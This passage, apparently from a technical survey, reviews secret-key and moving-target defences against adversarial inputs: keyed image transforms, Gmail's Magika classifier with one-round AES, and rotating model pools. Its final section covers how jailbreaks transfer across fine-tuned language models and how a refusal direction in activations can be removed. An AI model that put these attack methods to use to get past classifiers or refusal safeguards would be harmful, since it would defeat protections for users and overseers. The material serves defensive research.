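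Rearranging a whole picture also separates neighbouring pixels, and image networks rely on those pixels being close together. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* reports that a classifier trained this way got only 65% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs right, and 10% on ImageNet. AprilPyone and Kiya's defence in that paper divides the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and scrambles each block in the same secret order, which preserves the overall layout. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.8%, compared with 95.5% for an unprotected network.

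They also tried two alternatives to shuffling. Bit flipping inverts a secret half of the values in each block, as in a photographic negative. FFX encrypts that half with a cipher that turns numbers into other numbers. They then ran a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack with the model's weights but the wrong key, changing each pixel by at most 0.031, the usual limit. The attack succeeded on 3.3% of images with shuffling, 4.6% with flipping and 2.0% with FFX.

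### Forbidden values inside the network

*Sitatapatra* applies the key to the network's internal values instead of the image. The key sets random constants that strengthen or weaken different parts of the network's signal. It also specifies a rule that the internal values should satisfy, such as $2x^2 + 3x + 5 < 6$. Training penalizes the network for breaking the rule on ordinary pictures. When the network is in use, a value that breaks the rule sets off an alarm.

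The other network in the main tests had the rule $0.1x^2 - x + 2 < 3$. An internal value of 0.5 gives 7 under the first rule, which sets off the alarm, and about 1.5 under the second, which is allowed. An attacker who practises on the second network may therefore produce inputs that the first one detects.

The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were mixed. The table shows how adversarial inputs built on one network affected another. The first column covers two ordinary networks trained from different random starts, and the other columns cover two networks with different keys.

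| Attack | Accuracy, no keys | Accuracy, different keys | Inputs that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, 50 steps | 88.2% | 77.3% | 7.6% |
| C&W | 15.0% | 20.6% | 95.5% |
| PGD, 50 steps | not tested | 60.9% | 0.3% |

The alarm caught nearly all the C&W inputs, which changed some pixels by a quarter of their full range. It missed almost all the PGD inputs, whose changes were about a fifth as large. Many of those inputs fooled the second network. The keyed pair did worse against DeepFool than two ordinary networks did.

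Keys can also be too similar to prevent reuse. Adversarial inputs built on a network with the rule $2x^2 + 4x + 5 < 6$ worked about as well on the one with $2x^2 + 3x + 5 < 6$, though not the other way round. There are therefore far fewer useful keys than possible polynomials. *Sitatapatra* recommends a separate key for each bank that buys a camera system, but only several dozen for a mass-market product, because each key requires training another network. Running a network with a key takes only 0.6% to 7.5% more computation.

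### Finding the key or doing without it

A 4 by 4 colour block contains 48 values, which allows about $10^{61}$ shuffling keys and 32 trillion flipping keys. Trying every key is infeasible for shuffling and would take a lot of computation for flipping, but an attacker with the model's weights doesn't have to. AprilPyone and Kiya started from a random key, swapped two entries at a time, and kept a swap whenever it improved the model's accuracy on a batch of 128 images. Ten passes over every pair take about 11,000 trials.

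Inputs built with the resulting key fooled the flipping model 77.8% of the time. A partly correct key gave better results than a wrong one, so the search could use those results to move toward the correct key. With the same search, inputs fooled the shuffling model only 3.7% of the time and the FFX model 3.3%. FFX has as many keys for choosing positions as flipping does, so the number of keys doesn't explain the difference.

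Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found a way to attack shuffling without looking for the key. Their attacker has the classifier's weights $\theta$ and its training data. In place of the secret transformation, the attacker puts a new network $h$ with weights $\psi$, and trains only that network:

$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[L\left(f_\theta(h_\psi(x)),\, y\right)\right].$$

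The new network only has to turn ordinary pictures into inputs that the classifier labels correctly, so it doesn't have to reproduce the secret scrambling. The new network and the classifier together have no secret part, so the attacker can run PGD on them and use the altered pictures against the real system. This attack reduced the robust accuracy of block-wise shuffling to 0%, whereas other attacks that didn't use the key had left it at 69% under one of the two limits on the size of the change.

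Taran and colleagues anticipated this kind of bypass in 2018, so they required the system to hide its internal values. AprilPyone and Kiya's threat model instead allowed the attacker to have the weights as long as the key stayed secret. The bypass shows that this isn't safe for shuffling.

Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defence, LINAC. It trains a tiny neural network to reproduce each image, with a 64-bit key setting the starting weights and the order of the pixels, and gives the classifier some of the tiny network's internal values. They tried 100,000 wrong keys, and the best gave 57% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 93% for the right one. Guessing the key therefore failed, but other attacks did better. The defence's robust accuracy was 82% against inputs built on an ordinary network, 37% against inputs from 23 different surrogates, and 35% against the bypass. The last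 two figures are below the 46% that Mądry and colleagues got at the same limit from adversarial training, which uses no secret. Rusu and colleagues claimed only that the defence hindered attacks, not that the classifier was robust.

A secret key doesn't stop an attacker who can query the system, because the system applies the right key to every query. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) combined four image classifiers, each with its own shuffling key. Accuracy stayed at about 98% under three gradient attacks but fell to 1.54% under a fourth attack, which needs only the system's outputs.

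Averaging the answers of a random selection of the four models raised the last figure to 76.5%. However, each selection included at least three models, so there were at most five combinations, and Iijima and colleagues report no attack that averaged over them.

### Surrogates with other keys

Most attackers will have neither the weights nor unlimited queries, so they must rely on surrogates. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* (Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya, 2022) measured how well adversarial inputs transferred to a CIFAR-10 classifier that used 4 by 4 shuffling. All the networks were ResNet-18s, and the table gives the most successful of four attacks.

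| Surrogate | Inputs that also fooled the keyed model |
|---|---|
| Keyed model with the same key | 100% |
| Keyed model with a different key | 26% |
| Ordinary model with no key | 99% |

Attacks transferred less often from surrogates that imitated the defence. An evaluator who tested only surrogates with other keys would report a transfer rate of 26%, but an attacker who ignored the key would succeed almost every time.

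The 99% may partly reflect how Tanaka and colleagues prepared the images. They enlarged each photograph from 32 to 224 pixels across, so a 4 by 4 block covered less than one of the original pixels. Shuffling within such a block mixes up the colours but barely changes the shapes. The ordinary surrogate's success fell to 56% with 16 by 16 blocks, and to 24% with FFX on blocks of that size.

Later work on ImageNet found the opposite weakness. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) acknowledged that adaptive attacks can bypass block-wise shuffling. (MaungMaung is the AprilPyone of the 2020 paper, with the names in a different order.) A keyed ResNet-50 had kept 67% accuracy under the attacks in its original tests, but this fell to 10% when the attacker trained a surrogate with a guessed key.

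Their replacement starts from a public network and retrains only its first and last layers on shuffled images. It kept 70.7% accuracy against attacks made using a surrogate with a guessed key, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 80.2% to 72.0%. They tested a version that picks one of five keys at random for each query. The attack's success rate rose from 8.5% with one surrogate key to 14.8% with five, and they didn't test more than five.

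*Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023), a later paper by the same three researchers, studies giving every device its own key. They retrained one public image model on shuffled images, either by updating all its weights or by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and takes less compute. The attacker did the same with a guessed key.

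| Block size | Full retraining, no attack | Full retraining, under attack | LoRA, no attack | LoRA, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 83.4% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 51.6% |
| 8 by 8 | 82.6% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 7.6% |
| 16 by 16 | 82.0% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 0.7% |

LoRA trained less than 2% as many weights, but most of the protection disappeared. Inputs built on the public model hardly affected the copies, so similarity to that model alone doesn't explain the loss. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that, with LoRA, the first layer didn't fully learn the key's transformation. If so, the copies may have learned to rely on features that shuffling leaves unchanged, such as a block's average brightness, which would be the same for every key.

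Full retraining took 15 hours on four graphics cards, or 60 card-hours per copy. Giving each of 10,000 customers a separate copy would take 600,000 card-hours. The attacker in these tests appears to have used only one guessed key at a time, but a determined attacker could train hundreds of surrogate models and build inputs that fool all of them.

### The public copy of Gmail's file classifier

Researchers at Google tried this on a system in daily use. Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages. After a quick scan for known threats, it chooses a specialized scanner for the type of file, such as one for PDFs, with help from a small neural network called Magika. Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file (512 from each of the beginning, middle and end) and gives a probability for each of 113 file types. If it gets the type wrong, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find any malware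 in it.

Google had released Magika as open-source software, and Gmail used the same weights. An attacker could therefore use the public copy to find changes that would fool Gmail's classifier, without sending Gmail anything. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that changing 13 bytes was enough to mislead Magika in 90% of cases while keeping the files valid. Five bytes were enough when they ignored whether the file would still work. They had Gmail's permission and worked with its engineers on a defence.

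Magika's creators had warned that they hadn't designed it to resist attack. Gmail also has other checks, so fooling Magika doesn't guarantee that malware gets through. The study's aim was therefore limited to making Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system.

The number of changed bytes measures how hard the attack is, but it isn't a real limit on the attacker. People don't inspect a file's bytes as they would a photograph, so an attacker can change 1,000 of them as long as the malware still works.

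### Five private variants

The obvious remedy was for Gmail to use a private model different from the public one. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways to make it different. They assumed an attacker who knows the architecture and training method and can collect similar files, but doesn't have the private model's weights or secrets. To simulate this attacker, they gathered 20 million files and trained surrogate models on them.

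They first retrained the same network from another random seed. With one surrogate and ten changed bytes, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, down from 90%. But as they added surrogates and searched for changes that fooled all of them, the attack became nearly as effective as one on the private model itself.

A different architecture helped somewhat more against a single surrogate. The attacker responded by training surrogates with varying numbers of layers and other dimensions, which again improved transfer but didn't guarantee success.

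Next they hid which bytes the model reads, which is a simple kind of secret key. The private model still took 1,536 bytes from three parts of the file, but from secret positions up to a few hundred bytes away from the public ones. This made transfer from one surrogate much harder, but success rose above 90% with up to 4,096 surrogates, each reading from its own random positions. An attacker who could query the private model needed less computing, because the model's answers helped narrow down the positions.

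The fourth attempt was adversarial training, in which the private model was trained on files altered to fool the public one, with up to 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes. The model resisted changes within the limit used in training, but beyond it the attacks soon succeeded nearly every time. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with the 10-byte limit and to below 90% with the 15-byte limit. At Gmail's scale, even a two-point drop affects a great many files. An attacker can also train surrogates in the same way.

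The last of these variants changed the public model instead. Similarity unpairing, which Nasr and colleagues took from earlier work by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, fine-tunes the model that the developer intends to release so that its gradients point away from the private model's. The released model $f_{\theta'}$ minimizes

$$L(f_{\theta'}(x), y) + \lambda\, C(x, y, f_\theta, f_{\theta'}),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the private model, $C$ is the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and difference. Accuracy hardly changed, and attacks built on the released model alone transferred less well. But an attacker could fine-tune further models from the released one with the same kind of loss, and with enough of them the attack recovered.

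All these variants were harder to attack using one surrogate, and all except adversarial training kept the model's accuracy. The results supported premise 2 of the salting argument (an input found on one variant seldom works on another) but not premise 3 (nobody can, with similar effort, find an input that works on most variants).

### One round of AES

The defence that Google deployed scrambles the bytes before the private model reads them. It uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. Magika's 1,536 bytes make 96 blocks:

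1. Divide the input into 16-byte blocks.
2. Put each block through one round of AES with the secret key.
3. Join the results and give them to a network trained on bytes scrambled with the same key.

A round of AES replaces each byte using a fixed table, moves the bytes around, blends them in groups of four and mixes in the key. In the standard cipher, changing one byte of a block affects four bytes after one full round and all 16 after two. A surrogate with another key is therefore trained on differently scrambled data, and a change that causes it to make an error may alter the private model's scrambled input quite differently.

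AES normally uses at least ten rounds, which would make the scrambling much stronger but would also make files harder for the network to recognize. Files of the same type often have similar passages, but after ten rounds two blocks that differ in a single byte look unrelated, so the network could recognize little except exact repeats. Nasr and colleagues found that accuracy fell considerably as they added rounds. Accuracy also suffered seriously when they made each block's scrambling depend on the previous block, as secure encryption often does.

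Using one round is a compromise between premises 3 and 4. It leaves enough structure for the private model to learn from, but possibly also enough for an attacker to exploit.

One round is very weak encryption, because anyone who could compare blocks before and after scrambling could easily work out the key. The defence relies on the attacker seeing only the system's final behaviour, the same condition Taran and colleagues set.

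To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 surrogates with different keys and seeds, and searched for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, the attack misled the private model 20% of the time. Some of these may have been ordinary mistakes, since the model sometimes fails when enough bytes change at random. The extra step took less than a microsecond per file, and even three rounds took well under a millisecond.

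This result is much better than those for the other variants, but the comparison isn't quite even because the attack on hidden positions used up to 4,096 surrogates, eight times as many as the attack on AES. The 20% could rise with more surrogates, as the success rate did for every other defence the team tested this way. Nasr and colleagues conclude that having the open-source model gives an attacker no advantage against the new one, and their evidence supports this for the attacks they tried. They don't claim to stop every transferred input, and they note that inputs built on entirely unrelated models might still work.

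### Where the key stops helping

The Gmail defence has a key but no salt, because everyone who uses Gmail depends on the same service. The key makes a working input harder to find but doesn't make the attacker start again for each victim.

With a 20% success rate, an attacker may also succeed by trying repeatedly. If the outcomes for different files were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of five would mislead the model. The strength of the defence therefore depends largely on how many attempts Gmail allows and whether a sender can tell which ones worked.

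An attacker who obtained both the key and the weights could search the private model directly for adversarial inputs, and Google would have to retrain it with a new key. An attacker with only the weights might succeed with a bypass like the one that defeated block-wise shuffling. An attacker with neither could still query the deployed model. Nasr and colleagues report that attacking it directly succeeds more often than transferring inputs from another model, so the service still has to limit queries or watch for suspicious ones.

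The method also may not suit other tasks. Nasr and colleagues think it works here because file types differ so much that a classifier can still tell them apart after some scrambling. Scrambling might destroy subtler patterns. In the image experiments, shuffling 4 by 4 blocks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four points, and shuffling whole pictures made an ImageNet classifier nearly useless.

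## Models that change over time

An attacker who steals the key to Gmail's file classifier can use it until Google trains a replacement. A moving-target defence routinely replaces the model, or part of it, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. The benefit depends on how fast the model changes compared with the attack, and on whether the new model shares the old one's weaknesses.

### Repeating one mistake

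When Goodfellow called fixed models "sitting ducks", he had in mind the test-set attack described earlier, in which the attacker finds one misclassified picture and keeps resubmitting it. If the classifier's error rate is $r$, the first mistake takes $1/r$ tries on average. Over $m$ submissions the error rate rises to about

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}.$$

In the earlier example, with a 2% error rate and 10,000 submissions, this gives 99.50%, or 99.51% counting the first mistake.

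A classifier would need an extremely low error rate to resist this attack through accuracy alone. Goodfellow calculates that an error rate of roughly one in 10,000 would limit the attacker's success to 5%. This is too optimistic because it assumes that every search takes the average time, when some attackers find a mistake early. When the calculation includes these early finds, a classifier with that error rate gets about 37% of the submissions wrong. Limiting the figure to 5% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000.

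The attack also requires that failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker. In Goodfellow's examples, someone who wears patterned glasses to fool the face recognition system at a guarded entrance may be arrested on the first failure, while someone trying to get a fake image past a detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and see which ones it flags. Only one image has to get through, and it then spreads looking as if the detector had confirmed it was real.

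Goodfellow illustrates a changing model with the memorization defence, in which the classifier stores every input it has seen and declines to classify any that is repeated. Repeating an input no longer helps the attacker, so the error rate never exceeds the original 2%. No fixed model with the same error rate can match this. A spam filter could use this rule by marking as spam every message it declines to classify.

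Goodfellow offered this defence only as a toy example and listed its faults. Legitimate inputs also repeat, as when two people receive the same email and both ask the server whether it is spam. An attacker can add a little noise so that no two submissions match exactly, so the defender must also reject near matches. An attacker with a copy of the model can collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance, submit each one once, and reach a 100% error rate. Goodfellow hoped for a defence whose updates are so unpredictable that even an attacker who once had the whole model would soon lose track of it. He doubted that change alone would be enough, and expected that developers would also have to limit queries, let the model abstain, and get correct labels for suspicious inputs.

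### What redrawing a secret gains

Suppose a defence depends on a secret with $N$ equally likely values, and an attacker can test one value per try. If the secret is fixed, the attacker crosses off each wrong value, so the chance of success within $k$ tries is $k/N$. If the defender redraws the secret before every try, a wrong guess rules nothing out, and the chance is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^k.$$

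For 1,000 possible values:

| Tries | Fixed secret | Secret redrawn each time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 50.0% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86.5% |

Redrawing the secret raises the average number of tries an attacker needs from about 500 to 1,000. The defender could get the same increase by keeping the secret fixed and doubling the number of possible values, which takes one extra bit. Redrawing makes almost no difference against an attacker who gets only ten tries.

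Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight similarly argued in 2011 that moving-target defences for ordinary computer systems often bring much smaller benefits than people expect. They also tried to identify the kinds of attack that these defences do help against.

Redrawing the secret helps when the attacker wants to succeed more than once. The attacker needs about 600 tries to succeed 100 times against the fixed secret, about 500 to find the value and 99 to reuse it. Against the redrawn secret, the attacker needs about 100,000, because every success requires a new search. Redrawing therefore does little to delay the first success, but it can make replay, the easy part of the attack in premise 1, as hard as the search.

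Changing the secret helps much more when an attacker can learn from each try. Suppose a lock has four dials of ten digits each and clicks whenever a dial is in the right position. A thief who turns one dial at a time needs about 22 tries on average. If the combination changes after every try, the clicks are useless and the thief has to get all four digits right at once, which takes 10,000 tries on average. The gain is a factor of about 450 instead of two. An attacker who can only send queries to a model is like the thief, using each answer to choose the next small change to the input.

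The defender must change the model before the attacker's search ends. If a search takes $S$ queries and the defender replaces the model every $Q$ queries, the attacker can exploit the result for a share $1 - S/Q$ of the time. For a search of 1,000 queries, that share is 90% if the defender replaces the model every 10,000 queries, and 9% if the defender replaces it every 1,100. To stop the search from finishing, the defender must replace the model at least every 1,000 queries.

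The calculation assumes that nothing the attacker learned about the old model applies to the new one, and that the attacker searches on the real system. An attacker who searches on surrogates doesn't query the real system during the search, so no replacement schedule can interrupt it. If the defender makes every version by the same method, the attacker can use that method too and look for an input that works on most versions, including future ones.

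### Models made after sale

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, designed a defence for devices such as driver-assistance cameras. They assume that an attacker can extract the factory's model and training data from a car. Each car therefore makes its own models:

1. The car's computer copies the factory model and adds a random amount to every weight.
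2. It retrains the copy on the stored training pictures until accuracy on a separate set stops improving.
3. It repeats this until it has, for example, 20 models.
4. Every camera image goes to all the models, and the majority decides the answer. If too many disagree, the system reports a possible attack and can ask the driver to identify the object.
5. When the computer is idle, for instance while an electric car charges overnight, it makes new models to replace the oldest.

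The result is a salt combined with rotation, because the models differ between cars and also change over time.

Song and colleagues used the C&W attack to build adversarial inputs on the factory model. These inputs transferred to a single newly trained model 6.7% of the time for handwritten digits, 7.2% for traffic signs and 17.3% for CIFAR-10. With a vote among 20 retrained copies, the system classified 98% of the adversarial inputs correctly on both traffic signs and CIFAR-10. At the noise level used for the CIFAR-10 result, retraining from the factory model took 18 passes through the data, compared with 44 from scratch. A small NVIDIA computer made for embedded devices retrained 20 traffic-sign models in about 45 minutes.

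If the system treats any disagreement among the models as an attack, it raises false alarms for more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. On traffic signs, a setting that asked the driver to identify 4% of ordinary signs stopped nearly every attack, provided that the driver always answered correctly. Running 20 models for every image is also slow, so Song and colleagues let the system stop once enough models agree. It then used between three and eight models on average, depending on the setting, and took 20% to 50% as long as running all 20.

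These tests used a mild attack. Song and colleagues set C&W to make the smallest change that works, although they found that larger changes transfer more often. They also built every input on the factory model alone. Their assumptions allow the attacker to have the training data, so the attacker could follow steps 1 to 3 to make 20 or 200 models, then search for an input that fools most of them. They call the cars' models only a "quasi-secret" because the attacker knows the starting point and the method.

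### A pool that expires

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, applied rotation to a model on a server. Their system, also called Morphence, answers from a pool of ten models and discards the whole pool after a set number of queries:

1. Add random noise to the weights of a base model to make each member of the pool.
2. Retrain each member on a differently shifted or rotated version of the training pictures, to recover accuracy and make the members less alike.
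3. Train some of the members on adversarial inputs as well.
4. Give each query to every member and return the answer of the most confident one.
5. After 1,000 queries, switch to a new pool prepared in advance.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when nine of the ten members had adversarial training. SPSA is an attack that estimates the direction of the gradient from the model's answers alone.

| Attack | Ordinary model | One adversarially trained model | Morphence |
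|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.63% | 75.37% | 82.65% |
| One gradient step | 19.98% | 36.62% | 38.78% |
| C&W | 1.25% | 1.34% | 40.91% |
| SPSA | 38.96% | 59.08% | 62.83% |

Unlike a single adversarially trained model, Morphence kept nearly all of the base model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Amich and Eshete built the C&W and one-step inputs on the base model, so the last column shows how well attacks transfer from the base model to its descendants. The other two columns seem to come from direct attacks. Morphence's large gain against C&W is therefore less meaningful, because C&W transfers poorly, as it did in Song and colleagues' tests. Against the one-step attack, which transfers better, Morphence gained only about two points over the single adversarially trained model.

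Amich and Eshete also tested the effect of replacing the pool. They used SPSA to find inputs that fooled the first pool, then submitted them to the next four. About 87% of these inputs stopped working on handwritten digits, but only 21% did on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, about ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 images, and inputs with smaller changes might have stopped working more often. There is no reason to expect old inputs to keep losing their effect as more pools are deployed, because every pool is derived from the same base model and the fifth is no more different from the first than the second is.

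The time needed to make a pool limits how often the system can change. Amich and Eshete require that the pools in reserve last until the next one is ready. If $K$ pools are waiting, a pool takes time $T_n$ to make, and a query takes time $T_q$, the number of queries per pool must satisfy

$$K \cdot Q \cdot T_q > T_n.$$

A reserve of pools allows faster replacement only for a while, because the system can't keep using pools faster than it makes them. If a pool takes an hour to make and the service answers 100 queries a second, each pool has to last for 360,000 queries on average, far more than many searches take. The tests avoided this difficulty by using five ready-made pools for 5,000 queries.

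*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022), a later version, adds a detector that measures how far each input lies from the training data. Inputs beyond a threshold go to the adversarially trained members, and the rest go to the more accurate, undefended ones. In the paper's CIFAR-10 illustration, suitable thresholds lie above the scores of 85% to 95% of ordinary pictures, so the remaining 5% to 15% would also go to the adversarially trained members. This routing should improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can now try to keep an adversarial input under the threshold so that it reaches a model with no protection of its own.

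### Choosing models for the expected threat

In *StratDef*, Rashid and Such (2022) put more effort into choosing the models. Their system detects malware from a list of features that each program has or lacks, such as the network addresses it contacts. The developer trains many candidate models of different kinds, including neural networks, decision trees and random forests, and trains some candidates on adversarial inputs. The developer then tests every candidate against simulated attackers of varying strength. Each candidate's score is the sum of three performance measures minus its rates of false alarms and missed malware.

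The developer keeps either the five best candidates or the best of each kind, and gives each a probability of answering a query. The developer can set these probabilities by solving a game between attacker and defender, as MTDeep does. A simpler method is to rank the models and make each probability proportional to rank. With five models, the best answers 5/15 of the queries (33%) and the worst answers 1/15 (7%). The developer can also prepare different probabilities for calm and hostile periods and switch between them without changing the models.

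When every input came from the strongest simulated attacker, StratDef's best versions classified 52.6% correctly on Android programs and 100% on Windows programs. Ordinary neural networks classified only 7% correctly on the Android data. Much of the improvement probably comes from the hardened models in StratDef's set, because single models with heavy adversarial training also exceeded 50% on Android and 90% on Windows. The developer's selection process also used the attackers' test sets, which probably inflated the results. StratDef has a practical advantage over voting because it runs only one model for each query, and it answered about as quickly as a single model.

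### Replacing a model after a leak

Regular replacement is wasteful if nobody has attacked the model, so a developer might wait until it leaks. In 2022, Shan and colleagues proposed a system for this called Neo. The developer trains each version with extra hidden data that shifts its decision boundaries slightly. After a leak, the developer deploys a new version together with a filter that compares how the leaked and new versions respond to each input. An adversarial input built on the leaked version tends to fit that version more closely than the new one, and the filter blocks inputs that show this difference.

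Shan and colleagues reported that Neo could recover from seven to ten successive leaks, and from slightly fewer when attackers adapted to the filter. The number is limited because an attacker with several leaked versions can build inputs that exploit what those versions have in common, just as buyers can pool their copies. The developer also has to know that a leak has happened, so Neo doesn't help if someone copies the model unnoticed. It also doesn't help against attacks that don't require a copy.

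### Tests on malware detectors

The most thorough comparison of these defences is Rashid and Such's *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (revised 2025). They tested Morphence, StratDef, MTDeep and DeepMTD, as well as voting and a single adversarially trained network. In the earlier version, Rashid and Such (2023) describe DeepMTD as working like Song and colleagues' system. The attackers didn't know that they faced a moving target.

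In one set of attacks, the attacker trained four different kinds of surrogate model on the system's answers and submitted only inputs that fooled at least three of them. In another, the attacker altered a program's features step by step without a surrogate, using the system's answers to up to 500 queries as a guide.

| Data | Highest success rate with surrogates | Average success rate with queries |
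|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 96.3% | 72% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 42.3% | 69% |

The first column includes only inputs that had already fooled the surrogates, and the averages in the second column cover all the defences tested. The Windows detectors resisted surrogate-based attacks better because the attacker could add features to a program but not remove them. All the attacks modified lists of features. Rashid and Such ruled out changes that would break a program, but did not build and run the altered malware.

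DeepMTD and MTDeep did badly throughout, and in some cases the moving-target defences were no better than the single trained network. StratDef generally did best. Fewer than 1% of the surrogate-based inputs fooled it on AndroZoo, and the query attack succeeded only about 20% of the time on DREBIN. Rashid and Such, who designed StratDef, also report its failures. On AndroZoo, the query attack worked much better than the surrogate-based inputs had, and an attacker who knew which features are common in harmless programs could often evade both StratDef and Morphence.

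Their main explanation is that several of the defences hardly changed. An input that fooled DeepMTD, Morphence or MTDeep once fooled it again in all 100 repeated tries. DeepMTD makes new models only when idle, which never helped during an attack. MTDeep calculated that one network was best and used it for every query. StratDef did vary its answers. On the Windows data, a successful input worked again only about 53% of the time, but on DREBIN it worked again 95% of the time.

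Morphence changed its models too slowly. It kept each pool for 1,000 queries, while most of the defences were defeated within 100 to 150. By the earlier formula, an attacker who needs 150 queries to find an adversarial input can use it for the remaining 85% of the pool's lifetime. Rashid and Such also estimated how long each pool lasts by sending one input 10,000 times and noting when the answer changed. An attacker who knows this can finish the search before the pool is replaced.

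The other main cause was that models in the pool had similar weak points. Defences that combined different kinds of model did better than those made only of neural networks, and adding more models of the same kind didn't reliably help. Surrogates trained on a system's answers sometimes worked better than those trained on the original training data, because they also imitated how the system combined its models.

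Rashid and Such recommend that developers measure whether a defence really changes its answers, mix different kinds of model, and assume that settings such as the replacement period will leak. They also advise against letting users' queries alone trigger a replacement, and suggest adding a system that looks for suspicious sequences of queries. That system may matter most, since a search that takes 150 queries leaves little time for a scheduled replacement.

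### The cost of constant change

Retraining is the most obvious expense, but checking each new version may be harder. Goodfellow notes that developers normally freeze a model after testing because further training can ruin it, and that nobody could yet verify in advance that a training method would keep producing reliable updates. If each weekly version had a 1% chance of passing its tests with a serious fault, the chance of deploying at least one faulty version within a year would be about 41%.

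In Song and colleagues' proposal, a car would start using a new model once its accuracy met the manufacturer's requirement. Their validation set had 4,410 traffic-sign pictures, enough to measure an accuracy of 97% to within about half a percentage point. A new model that misread one rare sign every time could easily pass. An engineer can investigate that kind of fault in a single factory model, but not in thousands of models that cars make overnight.

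Users also notice changes that don't show up in average accuracy. Two versions that are both 97% accurate can disagree on up to 6% of inputs if they make different mistakes. Rashid and Such found that StratDef's answers to the same program varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on the Windows data. A detector might accept a software company's program on Monday and block it on Tuesday, even though the program hasn't changed. To reproduce the fault, the detector's developer would have to keep every old version and a record of which one gave each answer. An attacker who stole that archive could use the old versions as surrogates.

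## Varying language models and their prompts against jailbreaks

Most companies that offer a chatbot don't train the language model behind it. They take one of a few base models, perhaps fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and add a system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before each user's message. A jailbreak that works on the base model may therefore work on many products, including future ones. To prevent this, researchers have tried varying the model, the user's text, the prompt around that text, and the models that check it.

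### How well jailbreaks transfer

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how many jailbreaks survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight open models on five tasks, including mathematics and programming. They prepared jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests using only the base model, then tried them on the fine-tuned versions. The table gives average success rates for six of the models. GCG is the search method Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023.

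| Base model | GCG with the fine-tuned model's weights | GCG on the base model only | Newer attack on the base model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% |

Fine-tuning seems to give some protection against GCG. But Tan and colleagues designed the newer attack to survive fine-tuning, and it did better without access to the fine-tuned model than GCG did with access. In the earlier cost model, where a search costs $1,000 and there are 10,000 targets, a 69.6% transfer rate raises the cost per compromised target from 10 cents for identical copies to 14 cents.

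Other ways of adapting a model made little difference to the newer attack. Training on human preferences after fine-tuning lowered its success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, and storing the weights at lower precision hardly changed it. The success rate was often above 60% even when the attacker started from the wrong base model.

Jailbreaks can also transfer much better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes (strings added to the end of a request) on each of four open models. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. A developer who tests only one direction could therefore underestimate transfer.

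*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared 82 models from 24 providers. Models that gave similar answers were similarly easy to jailbreak, and a defence tuned on one model worked better on others that behaved like it. Defences tuned on three models were enough to cover all 82. The study measured how often each model was jailbroken, not whether the same prompts worked on all of them. But if three models can represent 82 for a defender, an attacker may also need only a few surrogates.

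### LLM salting

Vörös, a researcher at the security firm Sophos, designed LLM salting to stop jailbreaks from carrying over in this way. It changes how the model represents a refusal internally. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a direction in these activations that controls refusal. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. The direction is the difference between two averages:

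$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}},$$

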